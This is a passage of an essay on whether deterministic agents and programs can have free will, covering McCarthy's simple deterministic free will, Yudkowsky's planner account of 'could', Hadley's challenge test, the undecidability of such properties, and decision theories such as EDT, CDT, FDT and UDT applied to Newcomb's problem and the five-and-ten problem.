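- $\text{Occurs}(e, s)$ means that $e$ does happen in $s$.
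- $\text{Prefers}(actor, s_1, s_2)$ means that the actor prefers situation $s_1$ to situation $s_2$.
- $\text{Choose}(actor, a_1, a_2, s)$ is whichever of the actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ the actor selects in $s$.

Facts about Result alone don't determine the future, because they describe what would follow from each event that might occur in a situation, but not which event does occur. The theory becomes deterministic if we also specify which event occurs in every situation. The next situation is then the Result of that event.

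For an actor with two available actions, SDFW comes down to two formulas:

$$\text{Occurs}(\text{Does}(actor, \text{Choose}(actor, a_1, a_2, s)), s)$$

$$\text{Choose}(actor, a_1, a_2, s) = \text{if } \text{Prefers}(actor, \text{Result}(a_1, s), \text{Result}(a_2, s)) \text{ then } a_1 \text{ else } a_2$$

The first means that the actor does whatever it chooses. The second means that it chooses $a_1$ if it prefers what $a_1$ leads to, and otherwise $a_2$. McCarthy uses two actions only to keep the formula short.

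His example is a man called greedy John. In situation $S_0$, John can do $A_1$, which leads to $S_1$, where he has \$2 million, or $A_2$, which leads to $S_2$, where he has \$1 million. He prefers any situation in which he is richer, so he prefers $S_1$ to $S_2$. The second formula then implies that he chooses $A_1$, and the first implies that he does it, so the next situation is $S_1$.

$S_2$ never happens, but we needed a fact about it to work out what John does. If $A_2$ had led to \$3 million, the same formulas would have implied that he does $A_2$. A process with only one possible future can therefore use a theory that has several. When a chess program examines the pawn move, it represents the resulting position in memory. Computing and scoring that representation are real events that affect which piece moves, although the position never appears on the board.

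McCarthy adds that the Results an agent computes are approximate situations, not full states of the world, and that part of the problem of building human-level AI is working out what kind of thing they should be. John's $S_2$ contains only the size of his fortune, whereas van Inwagen's argument was about complete descriptions of the world. A complete description of $S_0$ would include whatever in John's brain rules out $A_2$. John's theory leaves that out, so he can consider $A_2$ without contradicting it.

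The formulas don't explain where preferences come from. John's greed is an axiom, and McCarthy says that a substantial theory of Prefers is beyond the scope of his article. So SDFW contributes something on alternative possibilities but almost nothing on sourcehood. A more recent proposal, *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, tries to cover both. Its agent also generates and evaluates alternatives deterministically, so that they are "visited, not sampled". But the paper adds that the agent's own learning history and viability make the difference to its action, whereas greedy John has no history.

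McCarthy (2000) thought that free will comes in degrees and kinds, and his later paper sketches one way to compare them. One situation is at least as free as another if a person in the first could bring about, by a single action, everything she could bring about by a single action in the second. For example, someone might drive to work instead of cycling so that she can shop on the way home if she wants to. This comparison works for deterministic agents because it depends on what each action would lead to, not on which one the agent will take. But people sometimes want fewer options, as when they burn their bridges or promise to love until death. McCarthy suggests that they may fear a change in their own preferences, or that the commitment itself brings a benefit now. He found the conditions too difficult to formalise.

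### Same moves, different programs

The tic-tac-toe program that looks up its moves in a table lacks SDFW because it never computes a Result. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist, built chess programs that play endgames with five or fewer pieces by table lookup. A program that looked ahead until five pieces remained and then switched to Thompson's tables would, by McCarthy's criterion, lose its free will at that point, just as its play became most reliable. McCarthy can probably accept this, because he asks whether an agent uses SDFW in a given type of situation, not whether it has free will in general.

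The human case is harder to accept. McCarthy says that training and practice often serve to replace comparison with automatic reaction, because comparison is too slow. So an experienced driver who brakes without thinking does not exercise SDFW, while a learner who weighs up braking and swerving does. Or suppose someone carefully works out the lowest price she would take for her house, and later turns down a lower offer without further thought. Most people would call the refusal free. McCarthy could say that she exercised free will when she settled on the price. But then whether the refusal was free depends on its history as well as on the procedure that produced it, and a table of chess endgames also has a history, since somebody's program worked out the entries.

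In 1991 the AI researcher Gary Drescher drew a distinction that helps explain why structure matters even when the moves are the same. He contrasted situation-action rules, which link a situation directly to an action, with what he called the prediction-value paradigm. A machine of the second kind, which Drescher called a choice machine, stores predictions about what each action would lead to and, separately, values for the outcomes. It combines the two to choose an action. McCarthy says that Drescher's notion corresponds "pretty well" to SDFW.

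A choice machine can adapt to a new goal because it keeps its predictions separate from its values. Suppose we want our two tic-tac-toe programs to lose on purpose. We can make the look-ahead program do this by reversing its scores for winning and losing, but for the table program we have to work out a new move for every position. This difference between programs that had played identically seems a good reason to think McCarthy's distinction is real, whether or not free will is the right name for it.

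It also gives McCarthy a better reason to avoid a generalisation that he considers. In the generalised formulas, the actor prefers one *action* to another, and the formulas need not mention a Result. McCarthy is doubtful about this because he can't see how to represent commonsense preferences between actions except as preferences between their results. A worse problem is that the table program satisfies the generalised formulas if we say that it "prefers" whichever move the table lists. If preferences between actions are enough, we can no longer distinguish a program that looks ahead from one that looks up its moves.

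An intermediate case is a program that stores a score for every move in every position and plays the highest-scoring move, comparing numbers without predicting consequences. Some neural networks now play strong chess by scoring moves directly, without an explicit search. McCarthy conjectured that successful chess programs must have at least SDFW, partly because a lookup table for the full game is infeasible. Whether these networks are counterexamples depends on whether something inside them amounts to working out consequences, which we can't tell from their moves alone.

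McCarthy sets no minimum level of complexity, disagreeing with Daniel Dennett, who had argued that free will depends on a system's being complex. McCarthy thinks greedy John may be about as simple as a system with free will can get. On this view, a lift controller that predicts the waiting time for each of two lifts and sends the faster one has SDFW. The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, instead looks for good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives.

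### Reflexes, frogs and apes

McCarthy thinks that almost no animal behaviour involves free will. A blink reflex protects an animal's eye, but the animal doesn't compare blinking with not blinking. If it weighed the advantages of pushing through some bushes against the danger to its eyes, it would be exercising free will. He believes a frog catching a fly reacts directly to what it sees, though he calls this his "prejudice" and describes an experiment that would change his mind.

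Suppose that an area of the frog's brain responds differently to different kinds of fly in its mouth, and responds in the same way, perhaps more weakly, when the frog only sees the fly. One could interpret the response to seeing the fly as the frog imagining its taste. If a frog that saw two flies imagined each taste in turn and then chose consistently according to taste, McCarthy would accept that frogs have SDFW. This experiment would involve examining structure directly, as one does when reading a program's code.

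McCarthy proposes an experiment that uses an ape's behaviour to test whether it can predict the results of its actions. The ape can push a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off a shelf to the left or right. The prize hits a baffle set by the experimenter and bounces either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus. With one baffle, success wouldn't show that the ape had predicted the bounce, because it might have learned which way to push for each setting. So McCarthy proposes six baffles, each with two settings, which makes $2^6 = 64$ combinations. The ape trains on 32 of them. If it then gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, he thinks it would be reasonable to conclude that it can predict the bounces.

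An ape with a memorised table would have no entries for the 32 new combinations, so behaviour can be good evidence of structure if we know what the agent has already met. But an ape could also succeed without either a table or a full prediction. If the last baffle alone decided where the prize went, the ape could ignore the other five. If each baffle either reversed the prize's direction or left it alone, an ape that could tell odd from even would only need to count the reversing ones. The experimenter would have to choose a layout without these shortcuts, and even then an ape that passed might be using one that nobody had noticed. McCarthy reports that Dennett told him of recent experiments suggesting that apes sometimes consider the consequences of alternative actions. If so, McCarthy says, they have free will in his sense.

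### What "I could" feels like

A program can have SDFW without knowing that it has choices, and McCarthy says this was true of the chess programs of his time. In his explanation of the human feeling of free will, the mechanism that generates our options uses a theory with several possible futures, and we can introspect on the stage at which it has found the options but has not yet picked one.

In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky develops a similar explanation in more detail, starting from a simple planning program. The programmer gives it a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions that turn one state into another. The program labels as "reachable" every state it knows how to get to from the start, then every state it can get to from those, and so on. If the goal gets the label, the program has a plan. Similarly, someone who can drive from San Jose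 to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, can label Berkeley reachable before leaving home.

The labels start with the agent's own actions. If you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, then you can break the window. The planner must treat every basic action as reachable by default, whether or not it will take that action, or it would have nothing to search. It also needs a label for states it has ruled out, since that saves searching. For example, a domino always covers two neighbouring squares, so on a board coloured like a chessboard, each domino covers one square of each colour. If the board has unequal numbers of the two colours, we can label "board fully covered" impossible without trying any arrangement.

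*Possibility and Could-ness* proposes that people have an instinctive planner of this sort, and that its "reachable" label feels like "I could". People mistake this label for a feature of the world, much as they might think that a coin lying under a cup really has a half-chance of being heads, when it is already either heads or tails. So when they hear that the world is deterministic, they take this to mean that every action but one should be labeled "impossible". This conflicts with their planner's labels, so determinism seems to contradict something they can feel.

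On this account, "I could jump off that cliff" means roughly that jumping is one of my basic actions and that I would go over the edge if I chose to. This can be true even if it is physically impossible that I will choose to jump. Yudkowsky warns that "could" can also imply some probability. For example, many people can truthfully say "I could have a heart attack at any time", even though they couldn't have one by choosing to.

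This extends McCarthy's account from comparing single actions to comparing long chains of them, and it explains why people who deliberate deterministically would find determinism hard to believe. As an account of human psychology, it remains a conjecture, since Yudkowsky reports no experiments on how people judge what they could do. It also doesn't resolve Danielle's case. Because picking up a puppy is a basic action, her planner would wrongly label the blond puppy reachable.

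One commenter on the essay objected that this sort of possibility only reflects our ignorance of psychology. Someone who knew no astronomy might say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning some, they could still insist that Mars could be anywhere "if it wanted to", which just means that Mars would be elsewhere if it were different. But nothing in Mars represents other positions, whereas the chess program evaluates the pawn move, and that evaluation is among the causes of its playing the knight move.

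The other objection came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that our internal algorithms may never enumerate many of the things we could do, such as outlandish ways of jumping off a cliff. He suggested talking about an internal space of states instead. His objection seems right to me, and it applies to McCarthy too. McCarthy says that people often drop actions with obviously bad consequences before they start comparing, and that the remaining actions are the ones they "can" do. This is why people say, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't". But under the automaton definition of "can" in his work with Hayes, a chess program can play a legal move that it never examined. So the options an agent evaluates explain how it chose, but they don't include everything it could have done.

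Yudkowsky also claims that nobody can write a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can possibly output. As stated, this is false, because the tic-tac-toe table does that. The claim is much more plausible for problems that nobody has solved in advance. Somebody had to examine the alternatives to fill in the table, and no such table exists for most decisions people face.

### Doing otherwise on request

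The model in Hadley's *Free Will and Physics* relies less on comparing consequences and more on defying predictions. It is a program that repeatedly decides whether to drink a cup of water. Its "thirst" rises until it drinks, and greater thirst makes it more likely to drink. It makes each decision using a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random. The program also has some "laziness" and a factor called "independence", which it satisfies by resisting attempts to predict it. If the experimenter announces "You will drink the water", the program becomes less likely to drink.

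Hadley's colleagues tested the program against people. A questioner gave stimuli to someone behind a screen. In half of the tests this person made the decisions, and in the other half she passed on the computer's. After ten exchanges, the questioner guessed whether the person or the computer was deciding. Questioners guessed correctly in 7 of 19 tests, and Hadley concludes that the program and the person were indistinguishable in this simple test.

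That is weak evidence. Someone guessing at random would average 9.5 correct answers, so the questioners showed no skill. But they would have needed 14 to beat chance at the usual 5% level, and a questioner who could tell the difference 70% of the time would reach 14 in fewer than half of such experiments. The people also had to pick their actions and explanations from preset lists, which made them sound more like programs.

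In the later paper, Hadley builds a more capable agent with several goals, a model for predicting the effects of its decisions, and weights for balancing those goals. For example, it might consider its hunger, its dinner plans and what other people are eating before it takes a second biscuit. Such an agent already compares consequences, so it has SDFW. Hadley thinks it still lacks what people recognise as free will, because asking "Could you do otherwise?" makes no difference to it. So he adds independence as a further goal, which the agent satisfies by responding to challenges. An agent that has always signed its name with its right hand will now often use its left if challenged. It can also challenge itself, record its responses, and report truthfully that it can do otherwise.

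Hadley's test for the alien visitor is therefore to challenge it to do something rare and apparently pointless or harmful, such as going close to a fire. It passes if such challenges change what it does. If it always does the sensible thing whatever we say, people will take it for an automaton. Hadley thinks the same test explains some superstitions. When a volcano subsides after people pray to it, it seems to have responded to them, so they credit it with a will. He also predicts that audiences will see free will in cartoon characters that respond to challenges and not in characters that never do. This prediction would be easy to check, but he reports no results.

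Hadley's test and McCarthy's criterion can give opposite results. A normal chess program has SDFW, but it fails Hadley's test because it still plays the knight move when told that it is bound to. A table program with a second column of moves for use after a challenge would pass Hadley's test without comparing anything. An agent that reliably does the opposite of what people predict is easy to control. Hadley's weights avoid this extreme because the agent weighs the challenge against thirst and laziness.

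Passing Hadley's test shows only that an agent could have acted differently if its reasons or circumstances had been different. A challenge is a new input, so the agent that picks up the pen with its left hand is in a different situation from the one in which it used its right. A forum post, *contra sam harris on free will*, distinguishes this sense of "could have done otherwise" from a stronger one, in which the agent could have acted differently even if we rewound the universe to exactly the same state. Hadley accepts that his test can't establish the stronger sense, but says people only ever mean the weaker one. He thinks someone who says she could have done otherwise means on a different day, in a different mood or with different prompting, and isn't talking about the position of every atom.

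By contrast, in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) says an agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another one at random. Hadley would object that adding randomness to a decision procedure doesn't produce free will. He points out that connecting a radioactive source to a simple processor gives something like a Geiger counter, which nobody thinks has free will. He is probably right, but most people would think a toy that does the opposite of what it's told is just as unfree. Hadley's later agent may be more plausible because it was already comparing goals before he added independence.

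### Whether a program could check

Rice's theorem doesn't directly cover SDFW because it applies only to behavioural properties, meaning properties of the function a program computes. For any program $e$, let $\varphi_e$ be the function it computes, which is undefined for inputs on which the program never stops. Let $C$ be any set of such functions. Rice proved that a program can decide for every $e$ whether $\varphi_e$ belongs to $C$ only if all programs compute functions in $C$ or none do.

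The theorem therefore covers properties that two programs must share if they compute the same function. The two tic-tac-toe programs compute the same function, but only one has SDFW, so the theorem doesn't cover SDFW.

*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) uses the halting problem to argue that no algorithm can always predict an agent's choice between 0 and 1. The argument as stated fails because it relies on a machine that outputs 0 if a given program $M$ halts and 1 if it doesn't, and no ordinary machine can do that for every $M$ without solving the halting problem. But a simpler machine is enough to prove this result about behaviour. It runs $M$ and then outputs 0, so anyone who could always predict whether it will output 0 could tell whether $M$ halts.

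Neither McCarthy nor Hadley discusses whether his kind of free will is decidable, but the same method shows that SDFW is undecidable. Take any program $M$ and any input $w$. Build a program $Q$ that first runs $M$ on $w$, throws away the answer, and then picks a tic-tac-toe move by looking ahead. $Q$ chooses by comparing consequences if $M$ halts on $w$, and otherwise runs forever without choosing anything. A program that could always detect SDFW could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

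One might complain that $Q$ behaves differently in the two cases, so that structure has nothing to do with it. A second program, $R$, avoids this. $R$ plays an endless series of tic-tac-toe games:

1. In game number $n$, it first runs $M$ on $w$ for $n$ steps.
2. If $M$ has halted by then, $R$ picks its moves in that game by looking ahead.
3. If not, it takes its moves from a table that lists the same moves that looking ahead would give.

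$R$ always moves, and its moves are the same whatever $M$ does. But $R$ chooses by comparing consequences in some game if and only if $M$ halts on $w$. So no program can always determine whether another program ever chooses this way, even if all the programs it has to examine always move and make the same moves.

If $R$ ever looks ahead, we will find out by running it and watching its internal steps for long enough, but we have no general method for confirming that a program never will. That hardly matters for an ordinary chess program, which looks ahead on its first move. The vagueness of "computing a consequence" is a bigger practical problem. Both proofs assume that we can recognise a comparison of consequences, and we may not be able to do so in a neural network that scores moves directly.

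In a finite system of automata, we can always decide whether an automaton $p$ can bring about a condition, in McCarthy and Hayes's sense of "can". Suppose that the system with $p$'s output wires cut has $N$ possible joint states. Starting from the actual situation, we list every joint state that some signal on the cut wires would lead to, then repeat this from each new state until a round adds none. If $p$ can bring about a condition, it can do so within $N - 1$ steps, because the shortest route never visits the same joint state twice.

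In the example with three automata, if the numbers stop at 4 and the wire from automaton 3 is cut, automata 1 and 2 have 25 joint states. A search that starts with both in state 0 and tries signals of 0 and 1 at every step finds only seven of these, and automaton 2 is not in state 1 in any of them. So automaton 3 can never put automaton 2 in that state. If signals also arrive from outside, we have to search through sets of joint states that the system might be in. There are at most $2^N$ such sets, so the search still ends.

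This search is the procedure Yudkowsky describes, applied to a complete model of the system. In McCarthy and Hayes's sense, an automaton can do whatever a planner with a perfect model and enough time would label reachable. Real planners have neither a perfect model nor enough time. Even 300 automata with two states each have $2^{300}$ joint states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent has to search a simplified model and stop early, so its labels can be wrong. McCarthy's chess player could give checkmate in three moves before he had found them, and someone who misjudges the width of a stream may be sure she can jump it when she can't.

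## Deterministic agents that reason about their own choice

Greedy John could compare his two actions because McCarthy gave the result of each as an axiom. Most agents have to work out the results themselves. If an agent is wrong about the action it takes, it may learn this from what happens, but it never sees the result of the other action, so it can't discover a mistake about that one in the same way.

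Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options, given its beliefs and goals, by considering what would follow from each. A deterministic algorithm will select exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it selected another. Soares and Fallenstein describe this difficulty for an algorithm running inside a virtual world in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. A programmer who asks whether the algorithm could have done otherwise therefore has to decide how the program should define the consequences of the options it won't take.

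*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces the problem to the agent being part of the world it reasons about. Someone playing a video game is outside the game, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures and ask what any button would do. A robot reasoning about a world that contains it has no such function, because its own action is one of the facts about that world.

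### Newcomb's problem

In most everyday choices, the obvious way of imagining the other option works well enough, but in 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a case in which the obvious ways lead to different answers. An agent faces two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains \$1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted the agent would take both.

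*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares three theories of how an agent should choose. All three recommend the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. They differ in how the agent should change its model of the world when it imagines taking an option.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) asks what the agent should expect if it learned that it had taken the option. Taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw this and filled box B, so the expected values are:

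- One box: $0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$ dollars.
- Both boxes: $0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$ dollars.

EDT therefore recommends taking one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print \$999,000 for the first figure at one point, but give \$990,000 for the same sum later.)

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by treating it as an intervention, as in Pearl's causal models, which changes only what the act causes. The predictor has already left, so the probability that box B is full is the same, $p$, for both options. Taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$, so CDT recommends both boxes whatever $p$ is. An agent that knows it follows CDT should expect the predictor to know this too, so it will put $p$ at about 0.01 and expect \$11,000 from both boxes and \$10,000 from one.

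Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and considers what would follow if that function had a different output. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both show 7336 if they work properly. The predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, so if the agent's function had a different output, her model would probably have given a different output too. The expected payoff under FDT is therefore \$990,000 for taking one box and \$11,000 for taking both.

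| Theory | What the agent supposes | What it holds fixed | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | It has learned that it took the option | Only what the act gives no evidence about | \$990,000 | \$11,000 |
| CDT | Something set its act from outside | Everything the act doesn't cause, including the prediction | \$1,000,000 × $p$ | \$1,000,000 × $p$ + \$1,000 |
| FDT | Its decision function had this output | Everything that doesn't depend on that output | \$990,000 | \$11,000 |

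EDT and FDT agree in this case but disagree in others. Suppose smoking is harmless, but an undetectable lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Standard EDT implies that a person who enjoys smoking should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. FDT, like CDT, implies that she should smoke, because the lesion contains no model of how she decides, and her decision function's output does not affect whether she has it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) ranks the theories by how much of the agent's model they alter, with EDT making large changes, CDT as few as possible, and FDT somewhere in between.

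McCarthy and Hayes's definition of "can" agrees with CDT. If we cut the wire between a program and the arm that takes the boxes, box B's contents stay the same whatever signal we send the arm. If the predictor made her prediction by running a copy of the program, FDT would have us also cut the copy's output wire and send the same signal down both wires. The 1969 definition doesn't require this second cut, because it treats the copy as just another automaton.

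Defenders of CDT admit that agents who take one box usually end up richer, but say that this predictor rewards irrationality, because the million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes yields \$1,000 more either way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, not to how it decides, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. They also point out that a follower of CDT would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction.

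FDT also has an awkward case. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if she predicts that the agent will take only box B on seeing it full. Under FDT, an agent that sees the million should still leave the \$1,000 behind. Kocurek, who favours CDT, says in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that this looks like leaving money on the table. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the verdict. They are somewhat drawn to the thought that an agent in front of two full boxes "could" escape determinism and take both, but an agent inclined to do that will find box B empty 99 times in 100.

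Their reply is a good argument for wanting to be an agent that leaves the \$1,000, but a weaker argument that leaving it is the better act once the agent can see the million. The two sides disagree largely about whether a theory of rational choice should evaluate kinds of agents or individual acts.

### An agent that knows its own program

The predictor can work out the agent's choice by studying its program. The agent may be able to do the same, which causes problems even without a predictor.

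EDT relies on conditional probabilities. The probability of an outcome $O$ given an act $A$ is

$$P(O \mid A) = \frac{P(O \text{ and } A)}{P(A)}.$$

If the agent is certain that it will not do $A$, the probability of any outcome given $A$ is $0/0$, which is undefined. Standard probability theory makes such certainty hard to avoid, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A deterministic agent that knew its program and input, and assigned probabilities this way, would have to be certain of its own act.

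Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT skips any option to which the agent assigns a probability of zero. An agent that starts out certain that it will take both boxes therefore has no other option to consider, so it takes both. If it had started out certain that it would take one box, it would have taken one. The agent's initial certainty determines its choice, regardless of what it knows about the boxes.

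CDT avoids dividing by zero because an intervention doesn't depend on how probable the act was. But someone has to supply a causal model in which the agent's act is a single variable. Soares and Fallenstein note that supplying one can be difficult, for example when an agent has spread itself over several machines.

*What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a forum post from 2010, takes a different approach, which *Controlling Constant Programs* credits to Vladimir Slepnev. The agent is a program, and so is the world. The world program calls the agent program at least once and then outputs a number, the agent's payoff. The agent has the full text of both. Neither program takes any input, so their texts already fix both outputs. The agent nevertheless tries to make the payoff as high as possible, as follows:

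1. It searches through all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if the agent outputs $a$, the world outputs $u$".
2. It picks the theorem with the largest $u$.
3. It outputs the $a$ in that theorem.

In the post's version of Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent once to decide whether to fill box B and once to decide what to pay out, so the predictor is never wrong. The agent can easily prove from the world program, without analysing itself, that taking one box yields \$1,000,000 and taking both yields \$1,000, so it takes one box.

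The theorem about taking both boxes starts from a supposition that contradicts the agent's program. In the logic the agent uses, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so if the agent could prove that it won't take both boxes, it could also prove that taking both yields a billion dollars. This doesn't ruin the method, because the agent would then take both boxes to get the billion, and what it had proved about not taking both would be false. Assuming that nothing false can be proved in ordinary arithmetic, the agent never finds a proof that it won't take both boxes, at least if its length limit leaves room for the further step to the billion.

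A commenter on the post asked why the agent couldn't go through this argument itself, conclude that it will take one box, and so get into trouble after all. It can't because the argument assumes that the agent's proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. We can predict the agent's choice because we are willing to assume that the system is consistent.

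This gives "could" a definite role in a deterministic program. The agent can examine an option because it cannot prove in the time it has that it won't choose that option. The post's author agreed that the model can be read as a formal version of Yudkowsky's account, in which "I could" is what it feels like for a planner to label an option "reachable". He preferred not to discuss free will there, however.

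However, we learn much less from the model about what *would* have happened. When the agent takes one box, the theorem about one box is true because the agent gets the payoff it states. The other theorem is true merely because the agent didn't take both boxes. Another commenter showed how this can cause a bad choice if we replace proofs with estimates. Suppose that option 1 pays \$1,000 and option 2 pays \$5. A faulty module is 99% confident that option 1 would pay \$1, and equally confident that option 2 would pay \$5. The agent takes option 2 and gets \$5. Both of the module's "if" statements are true, the first only because the agent didn't take option 1. If we judged the module only by whether such statements came true, we would give it a perfect score, although it cost the agent \$995.

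### Five dollars or ten

Agents that demand proof can make the same mistake. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the \$5, I get $x$, and if I take the \$10, I get $y$", where $x$ is greater than $y$. It takes the \$5 if it finds one and the \$10 otherwise. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the \$5, even though the \$10 is worth more.

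The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$. With $\Box P$ for "$P$ has a proof", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

Löb's theorem implies that a system can prove "if this statement has a proof in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can prove anyway.

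Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the \$5, it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10, it gets \$0". Then:

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof.
2. The agent finds a proof that favours the \$5, if it searches for long enough, and takes the \$5.
3. It gets \$5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. It doesn't take the \$10, so the second half of $P$ is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
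5. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. The agent's formal system can prove this, since steps 1 to 4 use only the texts of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, $P$ has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the \$5.

The agent's logic is valid. It takes the \$5 because it has proved that if it takes the \$10 it gets nothing, and that statement is true because it takes the \$5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Letting the agent think for longer doesn't help, since a longer search lets it find the proof.

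They admit that they rigged this agent a little, by having it take the \$5 if it finds a proof and the \$10 otherwise. A fairer agent would search for proofs of what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the better action according to the first one it finds. In this simple world, it finds the genuine proof first and takes the \$10. But if the world is a program that pays the same amounts and is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one stays almost the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

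A common suggestion is that real agents are never quite certain what they will do, because hardware can fail. This uncertainty removes the $0/0$ but doesn't make the answers sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because an agent with damaged circuits would do many other harmful things. If it always goes left for this reason, it learns nothing about the right path. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* concludes that an option's value shouldn't include what we would infer from having chosen it.

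A better suggestion is to make the agent try each option occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from what happens. This would teach it to take the \$10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that doing something unpredictably can have different results from doing it as a policy. Suppose someone is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. If the applicant inferred from this that stealing is profitable and adopted it as a policy, the interviewer would see that in her code and not hire her.

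### Taking the option one has ruled out

One repair for agents that use proofs is to have the agent look, before it compares options, for a proof that it will not take one of them. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that option. A comment on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* calls this the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it will take the \$5 takes the \$10.

Suppose our agent follows this rule. It has a genuine proof that if it takes the \$10, it gets \$10. A spurious proof would show that if it takes the \$10, it gets \$0. Since it can't get both amounts, the two proofs together show that it doesn't take the \$10. But the rule makes the agent take the \$10 when it proves that it doesn't, so its system would have proved a falsehood. If the system proves only truths, and the agent searches a little further for proofs about its own act than for other proofs,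 there is no spurious proof for it to find. The argument from Löb's theorem now fails at step 2, because finding a proof of $P$ no longer leads the agent to take the \$5.

In a system that proves only truths, the agent never uses the chicken rule. The rule works just by being in the agent's program, because it changes what anyone can prove about that program.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that gets the same protection without a separate rule. It follows a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which is closely related to FDT. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through its actions and checks whether the statement "if I take this action, I get this outcome" is provable in arithmetic. It takes the first action for which the statement is provable.

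They try it on a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent defects because, if the other program cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating has an expected payoff of $2p$ and defecting has an expected payoff of $2p + 1$. The UDT agent starts with the outcome worth 3. It finds no proof that cooperating leads to 3, and none that defecting does, because the other program would defect too. It then proves that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates.

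If arithmetic proved that this agent will not take some action, it would also prove that taking that action leads to the best outcome on the list, since anything follows from a falsehood. The agent would then take either that action, which would contradict the proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. The agent would therefore lose nothing from such a proof.

This protection covers only the agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same method to a different program, which can choose High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but always picks Low. It can be proved in arithmetic that this program doesn't pick Medium, and therefore that if it picks Medium, it gets 3. If the method checks Medium before High, it names Medium as the program's best action. False suppositions about another program can mislead the method in this way because proving that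 the other program won't pick Medium doesn't make it pick Medium.

The method also cannot be run, because it requires a way to find out whether a statement has a proof of any length. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of choosing well, not as a practical algorithm. Even as a definition it is incomplete, since it doesn't specify what to choose when chance is involved and no action provably leads to a particular outcome.

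### Whether a deliberator can predict itself

An agent with the chicken rule cannot prove what it will do before it acts. Some philosophers have argued that anyone who deliberates is in a similar position. Isaac Levi's slogan for this was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

The thesis has a weak version and a strong one. In Wlodek Rabinowicz's formulation, the weak thesis is that an agent choosing among options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends the strong thesis and Levi's own variant of the weak one, that the agent must regard every option as a serious possibility.

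Levi's main argument is about betting. Suppose Ann is choosing between red wine and white, and prefers red. Someone offers her a bet that pays \$10 if she chooses red. She should be willing to pay any price up to \$10, because she can then choose red and collect. If the price someone will pay for a bet measures how probable she thinks the event is, Ann must be certain that she will choose red. But then, by the weak thesis, white is not one of her options. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice, so a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that Ann should have probabilities for her options.

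Rabinowicz critically examines this argument in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*. According to Levi, Rabinowicz objects that Ann's willingness to choose red *together with* the bet doesn't show what she would pay for the bet alone, since she might be wary of the bet alone if she had any doubt about choosing red. Levi replies that if choosing red is up to Ann, she can't doubt that she will get red if she chooses it together with the bet, and if it isn't up to her, she isn't deliberating about it.

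In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), Joyce objects that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. His objection seems right. The bet gives Ann a new reason to choose red, so the price she will pay for it doesn't show what she expected to do before she was offered it.

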